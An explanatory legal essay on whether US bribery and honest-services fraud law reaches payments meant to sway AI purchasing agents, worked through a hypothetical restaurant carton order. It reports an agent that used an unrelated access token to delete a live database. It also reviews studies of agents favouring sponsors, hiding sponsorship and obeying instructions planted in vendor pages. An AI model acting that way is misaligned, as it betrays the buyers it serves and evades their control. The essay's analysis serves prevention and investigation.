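# Commercial bribery and honest-services fraud when the bribed decision-maker is an AI agent

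## How US law punishes private bribery, and where AI purchasing agents come in

Commercial bribery means giving or taking a benefit to influence someone who acts for a private business or person, without the consent of that business or person. It need not involve a public official. The United States punishes it mainly through state criminal law, though federal prosecutors also reach it through statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes. Legislators and courts developed all of this law for cases in which a human being takes money and betrays an employer.

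Businesses now delegate some of their buying to AI purchasing agents, software built on AI models that compares suppliers and chooses or places orders with little or no human review. The manager whom a supplier would once have had to bribe may no longer make the choice. US law is unsettled on whether it covers a payment meant to make the software favour the payer, and the difficulty starts with the original purpose of the commercial bribery offence.

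### A purchasing manager and 100 monitors

Boles (2014), in *Examining the Lax Treatment of Commercial Bribery in the United States*, gives an example adapted from the allegations in a real prosecution. A hospital authorises a manager to buy 100 medical monitors, which sell locally for $2,000 each. The manager agrees to pay one supplier $5,000 each, refuses to look at other quotes, and receives $200,000 from the supplier without the hospital's knowledge. The hospital spends $500,000 on monitors worth $200,000, and the supplier keeps $100,000 of the overpayment after paying the manager.

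The hospital here is the principal, the party on whose behalf someone else acts. The manager is its agent and owes it a duty of loyalty, which means putting the hospital's interests ahead of the manager's own in the matters entrusted to the manager. Anyone who owes such a duty because someone has entrusted affairs to them is a fiduciary, including trustees and lawyers. A bribe is a benefit, in cash or another form, that someone gives or promises in order to influence a fiduciary. A kickback is a bribe in which part of the price or profit goes back to the person who steered the business. The $200,000 is a kickback that the hospital, in effect, funded.

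The inflated price is only evidence of the wrong. Suppose the supplier had charged $2,000 and paid the manager out of its own margin. The hospital would have lost nothing on the monitors, but it would still have lost a buyer who judged suppliers on its behalf, which is what it paid the manager to do. Federal fraud law recognises that loss. The Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing* (2020) explains that the right to honest services can be violated even if the victim suffers no financial harm.

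Rival suppliers are the other victims. A competitor with a better monitor at $1,900 had no chance of winning the sale, however much it improved its product. Boles records that many people in business instead see such payments as hospitality that builds goodwill or as a way to help business run smoothly. That defence would be stronger if the payments were made openly, because a gift becomes a bribe when it is kept secret from the principal. A supplier that gives the hospital itself a rebate is competing on price, and a hospital that knows of a gift to its manager and agrees to it has not been betrayed.

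### Two meanings of "agent"

Lawyers and programmers use the word "agent" differently. In law, an agency relationship arises when a principal agrees that another person shall act on its behalf and under its control, and that person agrees to do so. *Confronting Percoco and Full Play*, by Correa Gaviria and Gursoy, takes this definition from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of agency law. The relationship requires consent from both sides and creates fiduciary duties. In computing, an agent is a program that pursues a goal through a series of steps, often by operating other programs. This usage does not imply consent or duty, so selling a product as an "AI purchasing agent" does not settle its legal status.

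AI researchers have nevertheless begun to borrow the legal vocabulary. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for software that bargains on a person's behalf, turns five duties of a human agent into events that a computer can check in a log. It defines loyalty as never binding the principal to terms worse than the principal's current limit, which is much narrower than the legal duty. If the hospital had set a limit of $5,000 a monitor, software that bought at $4,999 from a favoured supplier would pass the loyalty check, but a human manager who did the same for a kickback would have broken the legal duty. The benchmark does report separately how much value the software secured.

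*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) comes closer to the bribery problem. It describes a hypothetical shopping agent that a platform offers to its users, with a standing instruction to prefer certain sellers even when a lower price is available. The paper treats such an agent as working partly for the platform and uses the law's duty of loyalty to help explain what is wrong with that. This does not mean that the software itself owes the duty. Desai (2026), writing in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, would use agency law to find the problems and computer science to solve them, rather than impose rules for humans on software. Whether a court could treat software as an agent in the legal sense is a separate and harder question.

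### Three routes to a criminal charge

The United States has no general federal statute against commercial bribery, as Correa Gaviria and Gursoy note. Prosecutors rely instead on state offences and on two federal statutes they have adapted to the purpose.

Many states, though not all, make commercial bribery a crime in its own right. New York's basic offence, *Commercial bribing in the second degree*, is a misdemeanour that covers a benefit to an "employee, agent or fiduciary" without the principal's consent. Section 641.3 of California's Penal Code applies to both the employee who corruptly takes the money and the person who pays it.

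The Travel Act, which Congress passed in 1961 as part of a campaign against organised crime, makes it a federal offence to use interstate travel, the mail or other interstate facilities to further certain unlawful activities. These include bribery that violates state law, and the Supreme Court held in *Perrin v. United States* (1979) that this covers bribery of private employees. A state offence can therefore serve as the predicate offence, the underlying crime that the federal statute requires. According to the Daily Journal, the Department of Justice used the Act this way against Control Components, a California company. Prosecutors alleged that its staff had bribed foreign officials and employees of private customers, and they based the private bribery part of the case on section 641.3.

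Honest-services fraud is a form of mail or wire fraud in which the scheme is to deprive another of the "intangible right of honest services". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited it to bribes and kickbacks that involve a breach of fiduciary duty.

Bruce and Simeone (2025), in *Anti-Corruption 2025*, likewise treat state law as primary and the two federal theories as secondary. The federal theories are useful in practice because they let federal investigators take up a scheme that crosses state lines. None of the three was written for payments to software. New York's statute lists the kinds of recipient it covers, honest-services fraud requires a fiduciary, and a Travel Act charge ordinarily depends on a state bribery offence that involves the same kind of recipient.

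### What AI purchasing agents do now

Large companies already let software negotiate and commit their money. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) reported in July that Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI to negotiate supplier deals too numerous for any human team to handle, and that the resulting terms were binding. Smaller firms can buy such software ready-made. PYMNTS's *Procurify Deploys Fully Agentic Procurement Platform to Eliminate Manual Buying Processes* (2026) reported that Procurify, which sells purchasing software to mid-sized companies, added three more agents to its product the same month and called the platform "fully agentic".

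Consumers also use purchasing agents, and in these cases the principal is the individual shopper. *AI Agents Are Starting To Act Inside The Transaction* (Patel, March 2026) describes OpenAI's Instant Checkout in ChatGPT and Amazon's test of "Buy for Me", which buys from other brands' sites while the customer stays in the Amazon app. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, June 2026) adds Google's Universal Cart and a Robinhood feature that lets a user's agent trade shares and complete card purchases.

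How much a human still checks depends heavily on the size of the order. The most detailed account comes from Vladimir Keil, chief executive of Lio, a start-up that sells the technology, in a podcast interview summarised in Chinese by 鲍 in *a16z对话：企业级软件都将被AI Agent重做一遍*. Keil said no customer starts with a fully autonomous negotiator. At first, the software proposes a move in each round and a person approves it. As trust grows, customers widen its authority from purchases of a few thousand dollars to tens and even hundreds of thousands. Keil has a commercial interest in describing a smooth path to autonomy, but he said Lio still keeps human engineers in the process for strategic contracts worth hundreds of millions.

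Buyers sound even more cautious. In Russia, more than 75% of companies surveyed would not consider handing AI the whole purchasing cycle, according to CNews' *Бизнес использует ИИ в закупках, но не готов доверить ему выбор поставщиков* (2026). In October, the Global Supply Chain Council's *Procurement Is Buying AI and Forgetting to Redesign the Jobs* (2026) reported on surveys by the research firm Gartner. They found that 63% of senior procurement leaders expected AI to improve performance significantly within three years, while only 25% had redesigned jobs because of it. Those figures do not measure supervision directly, but they suggest that many firms have adopted the software before deciding who should supervise it.

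Small orders get the least scrutiny, and they add up. Keil observed that large companies had never bothered to negotiate purchases below about $50,000, so even an imperfect AI negotiator was better than none. The same neglect helps dishonest suppliers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical manufacturer in India whose AI purchasing agent may reorder supplies up to 50,000 rupees at a time. A vendor's catalogue page contains hidden guidance, in effect an instruction to any software that reads it to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and pays 20% above the market price on forty orders before the monthly human review. If every order had reached the cap, the manufacturer would have overpaid by about 333,000 rupees in total, but by no more than about 8,300 on any one order. The manufacturer is in much the same position as if someone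 had taken a bribe, though nobody did.

The level of human review affects both the legal analysis and the risk. If a manager approves each order, there is still a human agent whom a supplier might bribe or deceive, so existing law can apply. It may not apply when orders go out without anyone seeing them.

### The people and companies behind the software

People build and configure every AI purchasing agent, usually at more than one company. A model developer trains the underlying model. A provider builds the purchasing product on that model, writes its standing instructions and connects it to catalogues and payment systems. The principal, the business whose money is used, sets the agent's spending limit. An employee of that business enters the approved suppliers, price limits and preferences.

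*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident that shows how the roles divide in practice, although it involved a coding agent and no purchase. Anthropic had developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6, Cursor had provided the agent that ran it, and PocketOS, a small maker of car-rental software, was using the agent. The agent hit a problem with a credential, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held PocketOS's live database. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. Brinsa builds on this position to argue that responsibility should fall on whoever designed the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

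An AI shopping assistant's provider can also be the seller, which makes the assistant's loyalty unclear from the start. Walmart provides the shopping assistant Sparky and sells the products it recommends, so a shopper would be wrong to treat Sparky as a personal buyer. Owens and Law quote Walmart's chief executive as telling investors that shoppers who used Sparky spent roughly 35% more than those who did not, though some of that gap may reflect who chooses to use the assistant.

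### What has the payer corrupted?

If an AI purchasing agent replaces the hospital manager, the supplier still charges $5,000 for a $2,000 monitor, the hospital still overpays by $300,000, and the rivals still lose a sale they might have won on merit. But the software has no bank account to receive a kickback and no private interest that conflicts with the hospital's. If the decision-maker owes no loyalty, it is unclear what the payer has corrupted.

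One view is that nobody has been bribed when a supplier corrupts a hospital's AI purchasing agent. The supplier has tampered with a tool, which may well be a serious fraud but isn't bribery. A prosecutor might reply that someone must have received the money, and look for a provider or an employee who took it and owed the hospital a duty. A bolder view is that the wrong lies in depriving the hospital of an honest choice between suppliers, whether a person or an AI makes that choice. This view best describes the harm, but it is the hardest to reconcile with the statutes, which were written about disloyal people.

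The Department of Justice has taken a general position on crime and AI, but not on the bribery of AI agents. On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance on how prosecutors should assess compliance programmes at companies that develop, deploy or use AI, which the federal government now calls "Super Intelligence" or SI. "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense," the memorandum states, as quoted by Robinson (2026) in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*. That article opens with the example of an agent that reprices a supplier contract and books the order overnight. Under the guidance, handing a task to AI does not shield a company or its staff. Unplanned behaviour by an AI system also does not create criminal liability by itself, as Smalley (2026) also reported in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*.

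If the elements of the offence stay the same, that is bad for a company that hopes to blame its software. It is less clearly bad for a supplier whose payment reached only software, because prosecutors would still have to prove that the person influenced was an employee, agent or fiduciary.

A limited search of the web, news reports and research papers found no US prosecution or ruling over a bribe aimed at an AI agent, though it could have missed a sealed case or one that drew no coverage. The nearest decision it found is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which a federal court granted a preliminary injunction in March 2026 against an AI shopping agent that had entered Amazon's site with its users' permission but against Amazon's wishes. According to Patel, the court held that the user's permission did not override the merchant's prohibition. The dispute was about access to a website under federal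 hacking law, and it leaves open what happens when a merchant allows the agent in and pays for favourable treatment.

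## Who was paid, and did the payment change what the agent bought?

A restaurant chain in New York uses an AI purchasing agent to order cartons of takeaway containers. Two suppliers offer equivalent cartons, one at $10.00 and the other at $10.40. The agent buys 100,000 cartons from the more expensive supplier, and nobody reviews the order. The chain pays $1,040,000, which is $40,000 more than it needed to. The supplier has paid or promised $25,000 to get the order, so it would still be $15,000 better off than if it had matched its rival's price.

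The legal analysis depends first on who got the $25,000. Everything else stays the same in these five versions:

- Version A: the supplier pays the chain's employee who sets the agent's instructions, and the employee enters a preference for that supplier.
- Version B: the supplier pays the provider, which configures the agent to favour it.
- Version C: the supplier pays the money into a digital wallet that the agent can spend from.
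- Version D: the supplier's quotation promises the agent $25,000 if it places the order. Nobody pays anything.
- Version E: the supplier pays the money to the chain itself as a rebate.

Version A is closest to the case of the hospital manager who took a kickback on monitors. But here the employee only changes a setting, perhaps weeks before the purchase, and the software picks the supplier.

Version B resembles the platform's shopping agent in *AI Agents and the Law*. Much then depends on whether the chain knew of and agreed to the provider's deal with the supplier.

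The rebate in version E lowers the real price to $10.15 a carton. The chain has still made a poor purchase, $15,000 worse than the rival's offer, but it received the supplier's money itself and nobody has acted without its knowledge. Version D is the oddest of the five, because software has no use for $25,000 and the supplier may never have meant to pay. If the promise affects the choice, it does so as text that the model reads while comparing quotations.

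### Who owns the money in the wallet?

Software cannot own property under US law, so the $25,000 in version C belongs to some person or company. If the chain opened the wallet and can withdraw the balance, the payment looks like a rebate, except that nobody at the chain may know it arrived. If the provider holds the funds in its own name and lets the agent draw on them, the provider has received the money and the case is version B. If the employee who configures the agent has the password and can move the balance to a personal account, the case is version A, except that the money passes through the wallet first.

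Agency law favours the chain's claim to the money. *AI Agents and the Law* cites a rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* that an agent may not keep a material benefit obtained through its position. In the paper's example, a human buyer finds widgets for $9,000, bills the principal $10,000 and keeps the difference. The rule would support a claim by the chain against an employee who kept the $25,000, and against a provider if it owed the chain a duty of loyalty. An investigator would still have to establish who controlled the wallet.

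The account records are a better guide to who was paid than the label on the wallet. An investigator would want to know who opened the wallet, who could withdraw from it, and what the agent bought with the balance. The chain benefited if the agent spent the $25,000 on next month's cartons, while the provider benefited if the agent spent it on extra computing capacity that the provider sells.

A deposit could not have affected the model's choice if it never appeared in anything the model read, however suspicious the transfer looks.

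### When the provider tells the model to favour a sponsor

In versions A and B, the money goes to people and the model receives an instruction. Experiments leave little doubt that such instructions can work. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Princeton and the University of Washington, tested 23 models as flight-booking assistants. The researchers added a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions a provider gives a model before the user writes anything. The sentence suggested, but did not require, that the model favour certain airlines that paid the booking company commission. The model then had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

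The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer type, and randomized the sponsoring airlines in each trial so that brand bias could not explain the result. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight to customers who seemed well off 64% of the time, compared with 49% for those who seemed poor.

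Owens and Law cite this study as evidence that AI assistants are probably not on the user's side. For a bribery case, the study supports a narrower but firmer conclusion, that whoever writes an agent's standing instructions can change what it buys with one mild sentence, without breaking into anything or retraining the model.

The size of the payment seems to affect the model less than the instruction does. In a follow-up, Wu and colleagues told the models how much commission the company would earn, from 1% to 20% of the fare. Most models adjusted to the customer's interests but responded much less consistently to the commission. In the carton case, the $25,000 plausibly influences the employee or the provider, who then writes the instruction that affects the software.

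The result has held up on other models. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) reran the flight experiment on ten open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run, and on two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of 1,000 trials, with rates for individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. All of these models now trail the most advanced ones, so the exact rates are a poor guide to how the newest purchasing agents behave. The rates are relevant to firms that run cheaper models, which firms are most likely to do for small, routine orders.

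Telling a model to be loyal is an unreliable defence. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsored flight more often than before, frequently in over 90% of trials. Changing the procedure worked better. When Maier and colleagues had the user ask for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the share of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the open-weight models and from 53% to zero on the two OpenAI models. The restaurant chain could make such a table a standing requirement. That would help against a provider taking bribes, but less against the employee in version A, who could delete the requirement.

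The chain also can't rely on the agent to mention the arrangement. In another experiment by Wu and colleagues, a customer asked for a particular flight that had no sponsor. When the models brought up a sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The researchers found no false statements about the flights. An auditor reading the carton agent's explanation might therefore find only true statements and no hint of why it chose the more expensive supplier.

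Human approval of each order is some protection, though people can be steered too. *TourMart* (Yao Liu, 2026) summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 participants choosing an e-book. Those using an AI sales assistant picked sponsored titles 61.2% of the time, against 22.4% for those using ordinary search, and most did not notice the steering. That does not prove they were worse off, and *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) notes that the same research found no significant fall in a measure that asked participants to choose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. Harm is easier to establish for the cartons, since the two products are equivalent and the chain paid 40 cents more for each.

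### When the offer comes from the seller

In version D, the seller has no access to the agent's instructions but can still write text that the agent reads. The evidence that a bare offer of money would sway a model is weak. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested the popular belief that models work harder for a tip or under a threat in an August 2025 Wharton School report, *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* They gave five models 198 graduate-level science questions and 100 engineering questions, and asked each question 25 times under each of nine wordings. The tips ranged from $1,000 to a trillion dollars. Neither tips nor threats made any meaningful difference to overall accuracy.

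Results on individual questions did change, by as much as 36 percentage points up or 35 down, but with so many questions and only 25 runs of each, chance alone would produce some large swings. The bigger problem is that the experiment tested exam performance, not whether models would betray one party for another's money. A model that answers physics questions no better when offered a trillion dollars might still favour a supplier that offers it $25,000.

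*Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026) tested something closer to a bribe, using models that were current in November 2026. Nine models, including the GPT-6 and Claude 5.5 families, estimated account balances on behalf of a human auditor. The client's finance chief or the auditor's boss then disputed the estimate without giving new evidence. In some trials, the message also hinted at a job or promotion for the auditor. In the matching trials, a neutral sentence of about the same length, such as a remark about an office move, replaced the hint.

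The agents gave way less often with a career hint (52 of 1,484 trials) than with the neutral sentence (194 of 1,484). When the hint came from the client, they escalated to someone more senior in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 without it. The models differed more when the hint came from the boss. The three GPT-6 models escalated in 72% of those trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did.

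A supplier who put a promise like that in a quotation might therefore get reported. But auditing has written rules about inducements, which the models may have learned in training. Wang's reply form also included escalation as an option, while the carton agent may only be able to accept one quotation or the other. The career hints were aimed at the human the agent served, whereas version D promises money to the software. None of these experiments offered a purchasing agent money for an order, so any prediction about version D is an extrapolation.

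Simulated shops provide better evidence about the other things sellers do. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store that showed eight products at a time to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and labels over 500 scenarios in each product category. A "sponsored" label reduced the selection rate of a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time to between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on the model. The store's own "Overall Pick" badge raised the same product's rate from 10% to between 19.9% and 42.6%.

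These agents discounted an open advertisement but trusted an endorsement by the platform. A dishonest seller therefore has more reason to secretly pay whoever controls the ranking than to make the agent an open offer.

Honest marketing can also affect what AI agents buy. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing any features, then compared 200 purchases before the change with 200 after it. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Most of the individual rewrites made no significant difference, but one raised the share by 23.6 points. Rewriting a description in this way is not bribery, so an investigator who finds that a supplier's wording had a large effect on an agent has not yet found anything improper.

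Deception also works, at least on weaker models. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, simulated a market in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Some businesses made false claims about themselves or their rivals, and others included text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune, but with GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, the disguised instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

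*Faithful Delegates?* (Dylan Zongmin Liu, 2026), which introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, found a similar spread among 17 open-weight models. When the other side's message contained a planted instruction, the models obeyed it in 5% to 57% of negotiations, depending on the model.

An offer gives the agent a supposed reason to prefer the supplier, while a planted instruction is an attempt to take over the agent's task. An investigator should separate the two before testing either, because the agent could choose a quotation that contains both a promise of $25,000 and a disguised command entirely because of the command.

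### Replaying the purchase

Evidence about models in general cannot settle what happened with the cartons. But an investigator can rerun the purchase using the actual agent with the inducement removed, which was never possible with a human buyer. Researchers already run similar comparisons. *TourMart*, a tool for measuring whether a travel company's AI steers customers towards trips that pay more commission, shows the same simulated traveller the same trip twice, once with a sales message from a model that has been told about the commission and once with a plain factual description.

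In one set of 143 such pairs, the sales message produced a net 11 extra acceptances, or 7.7 percentage points, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.003). Yao Liu chose cases that were already borderline, so the effect would probably be smaller across all bookings. The same method of comparison still applies directly to the cartons.

The investigator first recovers the model version and the agent's inputs: the standing instructions, both quotations, the approved supplier list and anything in the agent's memory. The investigator then builds a second copy of this setup that differs only in the inducement. Replacing the suspect sentence with a neutral one of similar length, as Wang did, is better than deleting it, because some models also reacted to the neutral sentence. Both copies then run many times in a test environment that cannot send real orders. The investigator should fix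 the number of runs in advance, so that nobody can stop when the results look favorable.

The replay needs to be repeated because a model's output is partly random, so the same request can lead to different purchases. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, examined 1,536 chatbot answers to product questions and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. A single replay therefore proves almost nothing, whether or not the agent switches to the cheaper cartons.

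Suppose that the dearer supplier wins 31 of 100 runs without the inducement and 78 of 100 with it. (These numbers are invented.) The difference is 47 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is

0.47 ± 1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69/100 + 0.78 × 0.22/100) ≈ 0.47 ± 0.12,

or about 35 to 59 points. Chance is not a credible explanation for a gap that size.

The supplier won 31 times without any inducement, even though it charges 4% more for the same thing. AI buyers do make such mistakes. When Allouah and colleagues gave agents a choice between products that were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper one about 9% of the time. An agent may also be reacting to the order of the quotations or to how well the supplier writes. Whatever the cause, without this baseline the prosecution would be attributing all 78 wins to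 the supplier's payment.

The result gives a range for the chance that the inducement changed the one order the chain actually placed. The supplier won 78 times with the inducement and 31 times without it, so at least 47 of the 78 wins must have depended on it. The number could be as high as 69 if the inducement also put the agent off in some runs where the supplier would otherwise have won. The chance that this order would have gone to the cheaper supplier without the inducement is therefore between 60% and 88%. That might meet the civil standard of more likely than not, but on its own it would not prove beyond reasonable doubt that the payment caused the loss. Such proof matters in New York, where the felony version of the offence requires economic harm above a set amount.

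The same figures give an estimate of the damage. If the agent buys at $10.00 in every run that the more expensive supplier loses, its average overpayment is $12,400 without the inducement and $31,200 with it. The inducement therefore adds $18,800 to the expected loss on each order, less than half of the $40,000 the chain overpaid. This number is rather abstract for a single order, but more useful if the agent places the same order every month for several years.

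### What the replay leaves open

A replay measures how what the agent read affected what it bought. In version D that covers nearly all of the payment's influence, since the promise went straight into the quotation. Where a person took the money, the payment also had to change what that person did, and a replay doesn't test that. The employee might have honestly preferred the supplier, perhaps because its deliveries arrived on time, and then accepted $25,000 for a setting already in place. The replay would give the same result. The table below gives the comparison for each version and what the investigator would have to prove by other means.

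| Version | What to take out for the comparison runs | What the replay cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| A: employee paid | The preference the employee entered | That the employee entered it because of the payment |
| B: provider paid | The provider's instruction or ranking rule | That the provider adopted it because of the payment, and without the chain's agreement |
| C: wallet | The deposit notice and balance, if the agent could see them | Who owned the money and why the supplier sent it |
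| D: promise in the quotation | The promise | Who wrote it, and for what purpose |
| E: rebate to the chain | The rebate term | Whether the chain knew of the money and received it |

The rebate shows why whether a payment changed the purchase is a separate question from whether it was wrongful. An agent that counts the $25,000 as a price cut should respond to it, so a large difference between the two sets of runs might show only that the agent accounted for the lower price correctly.

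No number of runs can show what the payer intended. The supplier in version D might say that the promise was a joke or left over from a template, and a score of 78 to 31 would not rule that out. An investigator needs ordinary evidence of intent, such as emails, drafts of the quotation, payment approvals or a false description on an invoice. If a supplier tested several wordings on a copy of the chain's agent and kept the one that won most often, that would be good evidence that it meant to influence the purchase.

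A failed inducement does not clear the payer either. If the supplier wins 31 runs with the promise and 31 without it, the promise probably had no effect on the agent. But the supplier may still have hoped it would work, and bribery offences commonly cover offers that achieve nothing.

### Model updates and missing logs

A replay's accuracy depends on how closely the copy of the agent matches the original, which may not be available for long. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that purchases shifted substantially between products, even though the products had not changed, and that the agent went from favoring the bottom row of the page to favoring the top row. If the carton agent had a similar update between the purchase and the investigation, a replay might find an effect the original model never showed, or miss one that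 it did.

Maier and colleagues ran into this problem within months. They set out to repeat a study of 23 models but tested only the two OpenAI models they could still reach through an ordinary account. One of them, GPT-4o, recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, compared with the roughly 71% implied by the original results. They suspect that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name.

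Their first attempt also had three faults that nobody could have spotted from the published description. In one, the model that graded the answers had too little room to reply, which made the sponsored rate appear to be 4.7% when about 65% was expected. A defence expert would look for this kind of fault in a prosecutor's replay. The 95% interval does not account for such faults, because it covers only chance variation between runs.

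Investigators need to preserve small details of presentation for the same reason. Bansal and colleagues found that agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, so the investigator must know which supplier's quotation arrived first. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six models from three providers and found them highly susceptible to nudges built into the pages they were using. Extra reasoning changed which nudges worked but did not remove the problem. If the original agent read a supplier's web page, a replay that gives the agent a spreadsheet instead does not reproduce the conditions of the original purchase.

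If the exact model is no longer available, the investigator can still run the test on several nearby versions. An effect that appears in all of them is more convincing than one that appears in a single substitute, though it is still indirect evidence. The investigator can also check the reconstruction by running the purchase with the inducement included before removing anything. If the rebuilt agent almost never buys the more expensive cartons, the reconstruction is probably missing something. Past orders can also be checked, and if a supplier's share of the chain's orders jumped in the week of the payment, the jump needs an explanation whatever the replay shows.

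A missing quotation or system prompt is harder to work around. The investigator has to guess what the agent read, and a jury would hear about an experiment based on that guess. The agent's own explanation is a poor substitute, because the models in the flight experiments often didn't mention sponsorship. Version C also needs a record of whether the wallet balance ever entered the model's input. The Department of Justice's guidance of December 2026 has prosecutors ask whether a company can reconstruct what its AI did, which gives firms a reason to keep such records before anyone suspects a bribe.

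The chain has the order, the invoice and perhaps a short explanation from the agent, but it may not have the system prompt, the model version or the full logs. The provider usually has those records, and in version B the provider took the money. An investigator who suspects a provider should therefore demand that it preserve the records before asking it to explain the purchase.

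## Can software be an "agent" or "fiduciary" in law?

Suppose the replay shows that the supplier's promise of $25,000 determined the carton order. A human buyer who picked those cartons to collect the money would have been a disloyal agent, and the case would be simple. Whether a court could treat the chain's software the same way depends on agency law, the mostly judge-made rules about people who act for others.

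### The common-law test

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), agency requires mutual agreement, action on the principal's behalf and the principal's right of control. Courts often follow the Restatement, though it does not bind them.

The carton agent meets part of this test. The chain agreed to let the software buy for it, and the software places orders in the chain's name. The chain can rewrite the instructions, lower the spending limit or switch the software off, which is more control than most employers have over a human buyer. But the software never agreed to the arrangement, whereas a human buyer takes on the duty of loyalty by accepting the job. If someone asked the carton agent to promise loyalty, it would probably output the promise, but the provider could change its instructions the next day, and nobody could hold the software to its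 promise.

The Restatement also requires both parties to be persons. Its definition in section 1.04 covers individuals, governments, and organisations or other entities that can hold legal rights and owe legal duties (Powell 2020, *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*). A company qualifies, so the provider could be the chain's agent even if the software could not.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026) quotes comment e to that section, which states that a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or ...". The comment adds that "[a]t present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." An instrumentality is a thing that a person uses to do something with legal consequences. Animals are in the same category, and Powell notes that the Restatement cites a Massachusetts case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon under an armed robbery statute. In such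 a case, the law holds the robber responsible for using the dog and does not treat the dog as an accomplice.

The words "at present" allow for later change. Kolt also points out that the Restatement cites only one article for its position, published by Joseph Sommer in 2000, and omits earlier scholarship on the other side. According to Powell, Sommer argued that a programmed machine owes no duties, has no will of its own, cannot be sued and has no interests. Powell replies that this describes simple automated programs rather than systems that handle situations their designers never anticipated.

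That reply is strongest on the question of will. It is hard to say that an AI purchasing agent merely follows its programming when it chooses a supplier its makers had never heard of. But better technology does not resolve Sommer's other points, because nobody can sue even very capable software or collect damages from it unless the law changes.

Powell describes one possible way around this, proposed by the law professor Shawn Bayern. People would set up a limited liability company, leave it with no human members, and let software control it under its operating agreement. The company would be a legal person, so it could in principle be an agent and receive a kickback. The arrangement depends on the wording of each state's company law, which legislators could amend. It also wouldn't help with an ordinary purchasing product like the carton agent, which has no company of its own.

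The broader term "fiduciary" raises the same problem. A fiduciary who takes a secret payment can be made to hand it over, forfeit fees and pay damages. Software has nothing to hand over, so even if a court called it a fiduciary, the court would still have to look for a person or company to perform the duty and pay for breaking it.

### Statutes that mention "electronic agents"

Two US statutes call software an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999 that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to electronic records without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has a similar definition. It prevents a court from refusing to enforce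 a contract solely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

These statutes treat the software's action as the action of whoever used it. A contract normally requires two parties to agree, and lawyers in the early years of online trade worried about whether a business had agreed to an order that none of its staff had seen. In the carton case, the rule helps the supplier, because the chain cannot escape the $1,040,000 order merely by pointing out that nobody reviewed it.

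The statutory definition of "electronic agent" is a poor basis for a duty of loyalty, although a prosecutor might cite it to argue that legislators have already accepted that software can be an agent. The definition is broad enough to cover the checkout program on the supplier's own website, which nobody would call a fiduciary. It doesn't require the software's consent, and it includes no duties to the user and no remedy for disloyalty. Powell notes that the Restatement uses the electronic agent as its main example of why a program is a tool.

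The argument could even backfire, because if the law treats the software's choice as the chain's own, then the chain itself picked the expensive cartons and the supplier had no second person to corrupt.

### What scholars want from agency law

Legal scholars have argued about software and agency since at least the 1990s. Kolt reports that they seem to agree that AI agents are not agents at common law today, but actively disagree about whether they should be. John Fischer wrote in 1997 that if a business uses a computer as it would use a human agent, the law should treat the two alike. Anthony Bellia replied in 2001 that the resulting relationship would not be recognisable as one between principal and agent. For a bribery case, the important question is whether a writer thinks the software or the people behind it owe the duty of loyalty.

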